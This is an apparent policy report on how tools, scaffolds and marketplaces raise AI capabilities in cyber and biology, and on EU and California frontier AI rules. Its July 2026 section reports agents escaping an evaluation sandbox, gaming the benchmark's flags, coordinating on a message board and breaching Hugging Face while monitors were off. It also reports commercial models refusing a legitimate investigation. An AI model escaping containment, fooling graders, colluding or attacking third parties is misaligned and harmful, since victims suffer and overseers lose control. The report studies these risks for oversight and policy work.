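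After reading the code, reviewers install the submission in an isolated environment, following only the documented steps, and compare its behaviour with its documentation. The contributor must fix serious security failures before the listing can be promoted. Tenable can accept lesser problems with a written justification and a commitment to follow up.

This process looks more directly than the other reviews at whether a tool can carry out attacks. It puts written instructions that tell an agent to scan systems or guess passwords in the same class as code that does so, because "the risk travels through the instruction". Tenable expects most attack tools to fail at the policy decision, before any technical review. A penetration-testing framework can pass if it has proper authorisation, scope and controls.

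The Inspector sorts tools by what they do and doesn't measure how much they add to a model's existing capabilities. Reviewers may confirm that an attack works in a controlled environment, but Tenable describes no comparison of a model's results with and without the listing. Researchers have made such comparisons for hacking scaffolds. Tenable's separate quality checklist also focuses on protecting the user, with items on prompt injection, runaway loops, excessive authority, and scripts that make changes in the wrong account.

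Measuring how much a tool improves a model's attacks would make little difference for tools the registry already rejects under its policy. It would be more useful for the dual-use tools that pass, because a scanner that helps a little and one that helps a lot could receive the same classification. Even rejection has limited effect, because the code remains in the contributor's public repository, where anyone can download it and connect it to a model.

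## Biology tools: whether additions to a model can carry it past a threshold

Tenable's reviewers can establish what an attack tool does, but not how much the tool improves a model's attacks. For a biology listing, the equivalent measure is *c* − *b* from the literature-server example, and it determines whether a developer's rating still holds once users attach new tools. Researchers have been measuring the effect of tools and scaffolds for several years, first on everyday tasks such as arithmetic and later in cybersecurity and biology.

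### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with ten points on a coding test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve a model as much as an addition such as a tool does. For example, if a model would need five times the training compute to perform as well without a tool as it does with one, the tool's gain is five.

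Their example is Toolformer, a language model of 6.7 billion parameters with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and the extra training added roughly 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about 20 times as many as Toolformer. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 rather than just matching it, the gain was more than 20. On translation there was no significant gain, even though Toolformer had a translator.

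Most of the additions in the survey had a gain above 5, and several exceeded 20. Letting a model browse the web and choose the best of several answers produced a gain above 220 on one test of truthfulness. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures are rough, and they describe models that are now very old. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have picked tests that favored their methods. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in more than size and tools. The compute-equivalent gain is undefined when no model could do the task without the addition, because *C′* then doesn't exist. One system in the survey connected GPT-4 to a robot that handles liquids and carried out chemical syntheses, which no amount of training would let a model do without equipment. The measure therefore can't be applied to laboratory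 connectors, which are among the listings that would matter most for a threshold on automated biology.

### Software and cybersecurity

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracked over time how much scaffolds improved results on a standard software engineering test. It compared the strongest models in a very simple scaffold with the strongest agents built by outside developers. The difference peaked in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, a new model in a simple scaffold usually did worse than the best agent from the previous generation.

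The two lines later began to converge, possibly because newer models plan and correct themselves well enough to need less help. AISI was cautious about this explanation because scores on the test were approaching their ceiling and scaffold developers need time to catch up with each new model.

In cybersecurity, AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, including its command-line tool and instructions. The model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that an unoptimised one needed.

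Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found a much larger effect in 2025, when they asked six models to break into ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With ordinary tools, no model completed an attack on any network, and only one extracted a single file. When the researchers added Incalmo, a toolkit that handles many technical details, models carried out multistage attacks on nine of the ten networks. Some of Incalmo's tools were made for these scenarios, so the result probably overstates what the toolkit would do elsewhere.

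This is the clearest case here of an addition carrying models past a threshold. A tester who used only ordinary tools would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task. But the threshold was success on a simulated network, which is far below what developers mean by a catastrophic capability.

The advantage didn't last long. When Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model could attack some of the same networks without Incalmo, which its predecessor Sonnet 3.5 had needed. In the earlier notation, *b* had risen towards *c*. A toolkit that spells out steps a model can't yet work out for itself may therefore only provide early an ability that the next model will have anyway. That still matters for safety, because the developer's safeguards for that ability might not arrive until the next model does.

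### Biology agents

Comparisons with and without additions are rarer in biology. One of the more useful comes from the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent for bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Its developers removed one component at a time and measured the fall in accuracy:

| Component removed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
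| All skills | 36.59 |
| Persistent memory | 22.44 |
| Skills specific to bioinformatics | 19.02 |
| Planning that adapts to results | 6.83 |

When the developers kept the components and changed the model, accuracy ranged only from 77.07% to 82.44% across three models. In this system, written procedures, or skills, mattered much more than which of those models was used. ClawHub and OpenAI's directory also distribute skills.

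The figures probably exaggerate what a skill would add to a general-purpose agent. The developers designed the system around its skills, and removing a part from a system that depends on it can lower performance more than adding that part to another system would raise it. But other evidence also suggests that additions to a model can matter. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images, cites a result from BiomniBench, in which a language model grades each step of a biomedical analysis against experts' criteria. Changing the scaffold affected BiomniBench scores more than a full generation of models did.

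Agents need less support for simpler work. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), leading agents completed standard bioinformatics analyses with high success rates and without elaborate scaffolds. But they were fragile, choosing files by superficial features and often failing to check their inputs. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found a similar divide when it compared agents with PhD biologists who had coding experience. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that called for creativity.

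Scaffolds don't yet make up for models' weaknesses on longer projects. *OmicsBench* (2026) gave agents 97 tasks, each about the size of a research study and divided into several steps. It tested combinations of 12 models and three scaffolds, and none came close to a perfect score. Agents often chose answers by their own criterion instead of the one stated in the task, so a skill with better instructions might not help them.

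Whether the gap between models with and without tools is shrinking therefore depends on the task. It closes once a new model can do a given task alone, as happened on some of the simulated networks, but by then people are using scaffolds for harder tasks. Davidson and colleagues also noted that larger models often gain more from additions than smaller ones, since a model has to be fairly capable before it can use a difficult tool. There is no good reason to expect the gap to disappear for all tasks.

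### Saving time and supplying an ability

Some tools only let a model finish sooner, while others add an ability it lacks. One way to tell the difference is to give the model more time without the tool. If it eventually succeeds as often as it does with the tool, the tool only saves time. If its success rate stays near zero however long it works, the tool adds an ability.

AISI's improved cyber scaffold at least partly saved time. The older scaffold could match its success rate using nearly eight times as much processing, so a patient attacker with money might not need the faster one. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit on agents' computing also changed how capable they appeared and how difficult a task they could solve. Testers who set a tight limit can therefore mistake a slow model for an incapable one.

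Saving time still matters in practice. AISI estimates that AI can shorten the design of a plasmid, a ring of DNA widely used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. With web search and bioinformatics software, models can find the DNA sequences for a design even from general instructions. At the time of AISI's report, models still struggled to finish the design and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order. An expert could have done all of this more slowly without AI, but a beginner might never have finished.

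Most uplift trials don't isolate the effect of tools. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. That comparison measures the effect of the model (*b* − *a*), not the effect of adding tools to it (*c* − *b*).

Biological design tools are the strongest candidates for supplying an ability that a model lacks. These are programs, many of them AI models trained on biological data, that propose or evaluate proteins, genomes or small molecules. A general language model can explain how proteins fold, but that doesn't enable it to generate a workable new protein by reasoning in words. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how biosecurity researchers at first treated the two kinds of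 AI separately. They expected language models to "raise the floor" by helping novices and biological models to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts do something new.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) warns that when an agent connects a model to a biological tool, the combination may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined the two separately. An agent can choose a tool for a novice, prepare the data and interpret the result. For an expert, it can run several tools in sequence and use each result to improve the next design. The Forum's members are frontier developers, so the warning is a notable admission about the limits of testing models alone. However, the brief calls its conclusions preliminary and reports no new experiment.

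In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a research organisation, tested the first steps of such work. They asked seven frontier models which tool suited a given function, and many scored at or near 80%. Scores fell when the question described a realistic research scenario and the model had to work out which function it needed. The agents then had to operate two published tools, one for predicting how viral proteins escape immunity and one for designing proteins. Most succeeded some of the time, but few did so consistently. More biological detail in the instructions didn't reliably help, because failures often came from handling data and running the software.

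An MCP server could remove many of those failures. Its developer installs the design tool, prepares the software around it and lets the agent run it with a single call and a clearly described input. The agent no longer has to find its way through a code repository, as it did in RAND's test. Such a listing could therefore add a good deal to what an agent can do even when the underlying tool has been public for years, at least for agents that can't yet install it reliably themselves. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a server, so the size of the effect is unknown.

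The companies' safeguards also affected RAND's results. The most capable closed models frequently refused the tasks, especially those with viral proteins, or were stopped by a separate filter. In ordinary use, a connected design tool can't help with a request the model refuses. But capability thresholds concern what a model could do for someone who gets past the refusals, and by late 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

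### Building a tool instead of installing one

Whether a marketplace lists a design tool matters less if a strong agent can write its own. AISI and SecureBio tested this in October 2026 in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave coding agents the data behind three published tools and 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. The agents received the full paper describing the tool in some attempts and only its abstract in others. They scored each agent's copy of a tool as a percentage of the original's result on one measure.

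The simplest of the three designs small molecules, and its developers have never released the code. All four models in the study produced copies that were about as good as the original at generating valid molecules, whether or not they had the full paper. For ProteinMPNN, a well-known program that proposes protein sequences to fit a given structure, the results varied more. The table shows the average of three attempts:

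| Model | Abstract only | Full paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 8.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 8.4 points |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 8.8 points |

A score above 100% means only that the agent did better on the chosen measure, which it could optimise for, not that the copy is a better tool overall.

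Of the published experiments here, the one in the last column comes about as close as any to measuring the effect of the literature server. The full paper, which contains the methods that the server would return, improved every model's average result by five to nine points. The differences for single models are uncertain because the three attempts vary a lot. The models may also have seen the papers in training, in which case the text of a newer paper could help more. For the molecule tool, the full paper did not improve the result because the copies were already near the maximum score.

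The agents failed on the most complex program, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested only one of its functions. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% of the original program's score in its best attempt but averaged 23% when given the full paper. Its best copies produced an unnaturally narrow range of structures. Kimi K3 scored zero in every attempt when given the abstract. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known structures from a table instead of building a generator, which the researchers counted as a failure.

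So strong agents can already replace some specialised tools, and refusing to list those tools would do little to stop a user who has a capable agent, the training data and a rented processor. Refusing to list the most complex tools could still make a difference. Someone outside the study would also have to collect the data, which the researchers supplied ready to use.

The same result weakens proposals to control access to the tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests matching access to a tool's risk and checking its users. If an agent can rebuild the tool from a paper, those checks protect less than they seem to. Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a biological model's training. AISI found that this works well for protein models, but further training may restore what the developers left out.

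### Ratings of misuse risk

A marketplace reviewer deciding which design tools deserve a closer look could start from existing ratings. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the most extensive set, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers searched eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and laboratory automation, found 1,131 tools, and selected 57 of the most advanced for assessment. For each one, they combined a rating of the abilities that someone could misuse with a rating of its maturity and availability.

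RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 of 1,131 tools. Thirteen received a Red rating, meaning high concern, and 15 received an Amber rating, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Because these 57 were the most advanced, the share of Red ratings among all 1,131 would probably be much lower. Over 60% of the Red tools (at least eight) were open source.

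A marketplace can't keep those eight or more tools from anyone able to download and run them. It can only decide whether to offer more convenient versions. The decision still matters somewhat because novices lack convenience, but a refusal would do little to stop a trained computational biologist.

The ratings would be of limited help to a reviewer in any case. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, point out that the index doesn't name the tools it rated. This avoids directing attackers to dangerous tools, but it also means that a reviewer who receives a protein design server can't check whether the program behind it is rated Red. RAND is building an observatory that will keep the ratings up to date and share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own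 tools. A marketplace could ask for the calculator's result with each biology submission, but RAND doesn't intend the result as a safety certificate, and a developer could enter favourable answers.

The index also rates each tool by itself. Zakaria warns that the risk changes when someone connects a tool to a general-purpose model that can plan, or builds it into an agent that repeats and improves designs. An Amber tool with a strong agent could be more worrying than a Red tool that only a specialist can use. To account for that, a reviewer would need both the tool's rating and the model's.

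### The distance to a threshold

A listing can't take the most capable closed models past the lower biological threshold for the first time, because OpenAI and Anthropic already apply the safeguards meant for that level. Additions matter more at the next threshold, where the model would help create new threats or carry out biological work through connected equipment.

In OpenAI's published results, Astra fell 0.072 short of the threshold on the viral-shell test for Critical capability. In other evaluations, scaffolds and skills have raised results by ten percentage points or far more. The scales differ, and Astra already had tools, so these gains can't be added directly to its score. But the margin is small enough that whether Astra reached the threshold might depend on which tools OpenAI chose. OpenAI didn't rely on that test alone.

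Some weaker models, including open-weight ones, have not yet reached the lower threshold. By mid-2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. A good scaffold and a design tool could plausibly make up for part of a similar lag in biology, though nobody appears to have measured this. Neither a developer's monitoring nor a marketplace's review would necessarily cover a model with these additions.

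The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing models and biological tools in combination. The running costs look manageable for tests done entirely on a computer. In the ReproBAIT study, model use and processor time cost an average of $12.73 to $31.24 per attempt, depending on the tool. A developer could repeat an existing biology test with and without a newly popular design tool at a similar cost per attempt. Experts would still have to write safe and realistic tasks, and testing a connector that operates laboratory equipment would also require the laboratory.

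## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is itself risky. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. No person directed the attack, and no marketplace agent, tool or skill was involved.

On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid, and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts,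 and they warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of those relies on OpenAI's own statements.

### The test and the models

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests from customers. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service OpenAI hosted internally.

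The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company never intended to release it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, though with safeguards that the test version lacked. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype and 5% to Sol.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its environment for another way to get a passing score.

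### From the first signs to disclosure

The agents had been misusing the package service for two months before the breach, and OpenAI's staff had seen some of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | In a training run, an agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file; the service gradually becomes a message board |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
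| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to the service; after an alert, on-call staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity makes the service fail; OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the service and resumes cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials online and shares them |
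| July 11–12 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access to several clusters |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19–21 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it discloses its role |

The agents combined previously unknown software flaws with credentials exposed online. They entered Hugging Face by uploading datasets that its servers processed unsafely, and in under 13 hours they went from running code in one server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

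### The scale of the attack and its purpose

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to extracts from its timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most failed (Fortune, 2026), but the agents still ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

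Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some declined. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." But more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase joined the attack.

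The companies first said that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) described them in July as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. The agents had also read the paper on the benchmark and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool that grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

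### How each company found out

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also used AI to analyse the attackers' log in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers.

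The attack had already slowed by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them, in which case luck helped limit the damage.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about a separate intrusion, in which agents were breaking into its own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

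OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff had received one, traced it to the right evaluation and let the run continue.

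### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment and locked away the prototype's weights. It now requires separate virtual machines for high-risk code and stricter limits on network access. Monitors must read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward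 models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which addresses the agents' behaviour more directly than a stronger barrier around the test does.

On July 23, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the breach as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. Delangue had said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, which might make such a case difficult.

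By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations about unwanted activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The cases included bypassed access controls and "agent spam", OpenAI's name for posts that agents leave on other people's sites. The company still considered the Hugging Face breach the most severe. It had first treated the breach mainly as a security problem but now attributed it to misalignment.

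### Where the dangerous ability came from

The agents started with ordinary tools, such as a command line and a package installer, and wrote most of the other tools they needed, so a marketplace reviewer would have had no listing to examine. Even a perfect review of every plugin in OpenAI's directory would have revealed nothing about the prototype, which was never available to plugin users.

Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. The message board worked as an unplanned scaffold that let them share code, credentials and instructions. A test of a single isolated agent would have missed what they could do together, so developers need to test groups of agents too. Marketplaces can't easily do this because they don't control how many copies of an agent a customer runs or whether the copies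 can communicate.

The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's process. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That rating would have required OpenAI to halt development under its framework. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the model qualified.

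The attack fits much of the definition, since the agents found and exploited unknown flaws without human help. It is weaker evidence that they could do so across many hardened critical systems. OpenAI's technical report does not rate the prototype, and the Critical rating OpenAI announced in September was for a different model, Astra. The prototype caused this harm without ever being a candidate for release, so one of the framework's main triggers for an assessment did not apply.

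Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses critics' disagreement over whether to blame the test environment or the model. The evidence supports blaming both. Better isolation would probably have kept the agents off the internet, and a better-aligned model would have stopped at the limits of its task. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. That result shows how models tend to behave under those conditions, but someone who wanted an attack could give them different instructions.

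The breach illustrates a risk in proposals that marketplaces test for dangerous capabilities themselves. To measure how much a hacking tool adds to a model's capabilities, a marketplace would have to connect the tool to a strong model, turn off the model's refusals and let it attempt real attacks. OpenAI was running a broadly similar test when it lost control of its agents. A marketplace with less experience containing such models could create a larger risk than the one it was trying to measure.

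### Uploaded content as the way in

Ordinary platform security still mattered a great deal. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 had targeted people who downloaded files from Hugging Face, whereas the July attack used datasets to target the servers that processed them. Marketplaces also process submissions. OpenAI accepts ZIP files of skills, and Tenable's reviewers install some submissions to test them. A person or an AI agent could use a scanner or test machine with too much access to break into the marketplace itself.

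Marketplaces already know many of the relevant precautions, such as isolating the machines that open uploads, limiting what those machines can reach and quickly revoking exposed credentials. They can do all of this without estimating how capable the attacker's model is. Checking uploads against a list of known malware would have been less useful in this breach, because the agents used flaws that nobody had catalogued.

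Verifying publishers has a similar weakness. The agents used credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users. An agent with a verified developer's login might be able to submit a marketplace listing or update under that developer's name, and the identity check would make the submission look more trustworthy. OpenAI's daily rescans of published servers would offer some protection, since they check a listing's contents as well as who submitted it.

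The breach was a single incident that involved no marketplace agent, so it cannot show how much a listing could add to a model, or whether marketplace reviewers would notice. It is also a poor guide to how often customers' agents might behave this way, because OpenAI had combined a very persistent prototype, reduced safeguards and impossible tasks. The absence of any listing is weak evidence about laboratory connectors, because a capable model can do much of the work of hacking with general-purpose software but may depend more on specialised tools or equipment in biology.

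## The European Code of Practice and California's frontier AI law

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but the European Union and California now require them from developers of the most capable models. Both place the duty to assess catastrophic risk on the company that trains the model. A firm that builds an agent on the model has far fewer such duties, and a marketplace that sells the agent has almost none. Unlike California's law, the European rules expect a developer to consider the tools and software that other people connect to its model.

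### Who owes duties on catastrophic risk

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are among the most advanced available. A model qualifies by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computing. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

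Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

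California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The table compares it with the European rules, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law's text.

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10²⁵ FLOP by default, plus any the Commission designates | Above 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer |
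| Companies | Any provider of such a model | Anyone who trains such a model; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
| Harm | Four risks that every signatory assesses: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
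| Main duties | A safety framework, a full risk assessment before release, and a report to the Commission's AI Office that the provider keeps up to date | A published safety framework, a transparency report at release, and reports of critical incidents |

Under SB 53, a risk also counts as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. An attack by a hacking agent that a criminal closely directs would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The European Code covers such attacks because its definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

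California's law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If the literature server returns a published virus protocol and the model repeats it, that answer alone wouldn't count. A correct diagnosis of why the protocol failed in someone's laboratory might count, because it may not appear in any public source.

### The rules in force in December 2026

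The European duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand information, test models, require safety measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

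So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission says technical discussions with providers are its preferred tool. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

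SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. California's Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

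### A firm with a scaffold and ten tools

Suppose a firm buys access to a frontier model from its developer, adds a scaffold and ten tools, and sells the resulting agent through a marketplace to customers in Europe and California. Nine of the tools search databases, run calculations or draft reports, and the tenth sends instructions to an automated laboratory.

The firm would take on the European duties on systemic risk if it became the provider of a modified model. Under the European Commission's indicative test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Adding a scaffold and tools involves no training, so it uses none of this compute. Even a firm that fine-tuned a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵, twice the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk group. If a firm can't find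 out or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional.

The formula is a proxy for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A laboratory tool could conceivably do that without any training, but the argument that the firm should therefore count as a provider looks weak. The Commission's guidelines treat building a model into a product separately from modifying it, and the Code treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model. Still, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

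However, the firm could become the model's provider even without modifying it. If the developer released the model outside Europe and clearly excluded its use in the EU, a firm that built it into a product for the European market would take on the provider's duties. This could happen to a firm that builds on an open-weight model without checking the developer's terms.

Otherwise, the firm is probably the provider of an "AI system", the Act's term for a product such as an agent. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the system rules that began to apply or became enforceable in August. Interactive systems must tell users they are dealing with AI, AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, and the Act bans some practices, such as harmful manipulation. None of these rules requires the firm to check whether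 its agent could help someone make a weapon.

The Act's heavier rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover certain sensitive uses, won't apply until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives these revised dates. In California, the firm has no obligations under SB 53 because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

The marketplace has even fewer duties. When a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the Commission regards the developer, not the host, as the provider. The same reasoning should apply to a marketplace that lists an agent. SB 53 creates no duties for marketplaces either, though a marketplace could report a critical incident to the state, as any member of the public can. Microsoft and Amazon may owe duties for models they train, but not for every agent they sell.

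The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to provide a way to report illegal content, and marketplaces that sell to consumers must collect identity and contact details from traders. The trader checks resemble OpenAI's verification of plugin developers. The largest platforms must also assess risks from their services, including risks to public security and public health. A very large agent marketplace might have to consider dangerous listings under that duty, but the Act has no capability thresholds for AI.

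Supervision is similarly split between the AI Office, which supervises the model's developer, and national authorities, which enforce the transparency rules and bans for most agents that other companies build. If the developer sold the same agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. National authorities may take time to become effective, since only eight EU countries had named their contact points to the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

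### When the model's developer must reassess

The model's developer must still take some account of the firm's agent. Before releasing a model, a signatory of the European Commission's Code writes a Model Report that explains why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer could list connecting the model to an automated laboratory as one such condition.

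The tests behind the report must match the scaffolds and tools that the developer expects people to use. These include integrations planned for the new model and ones already in use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out similar use of the new model. So a popular marketplace tool for today's model should influence how the developer tests the next one. This is probably the Code's most useful provision for marketplace tools, because it applies before the new model is available.

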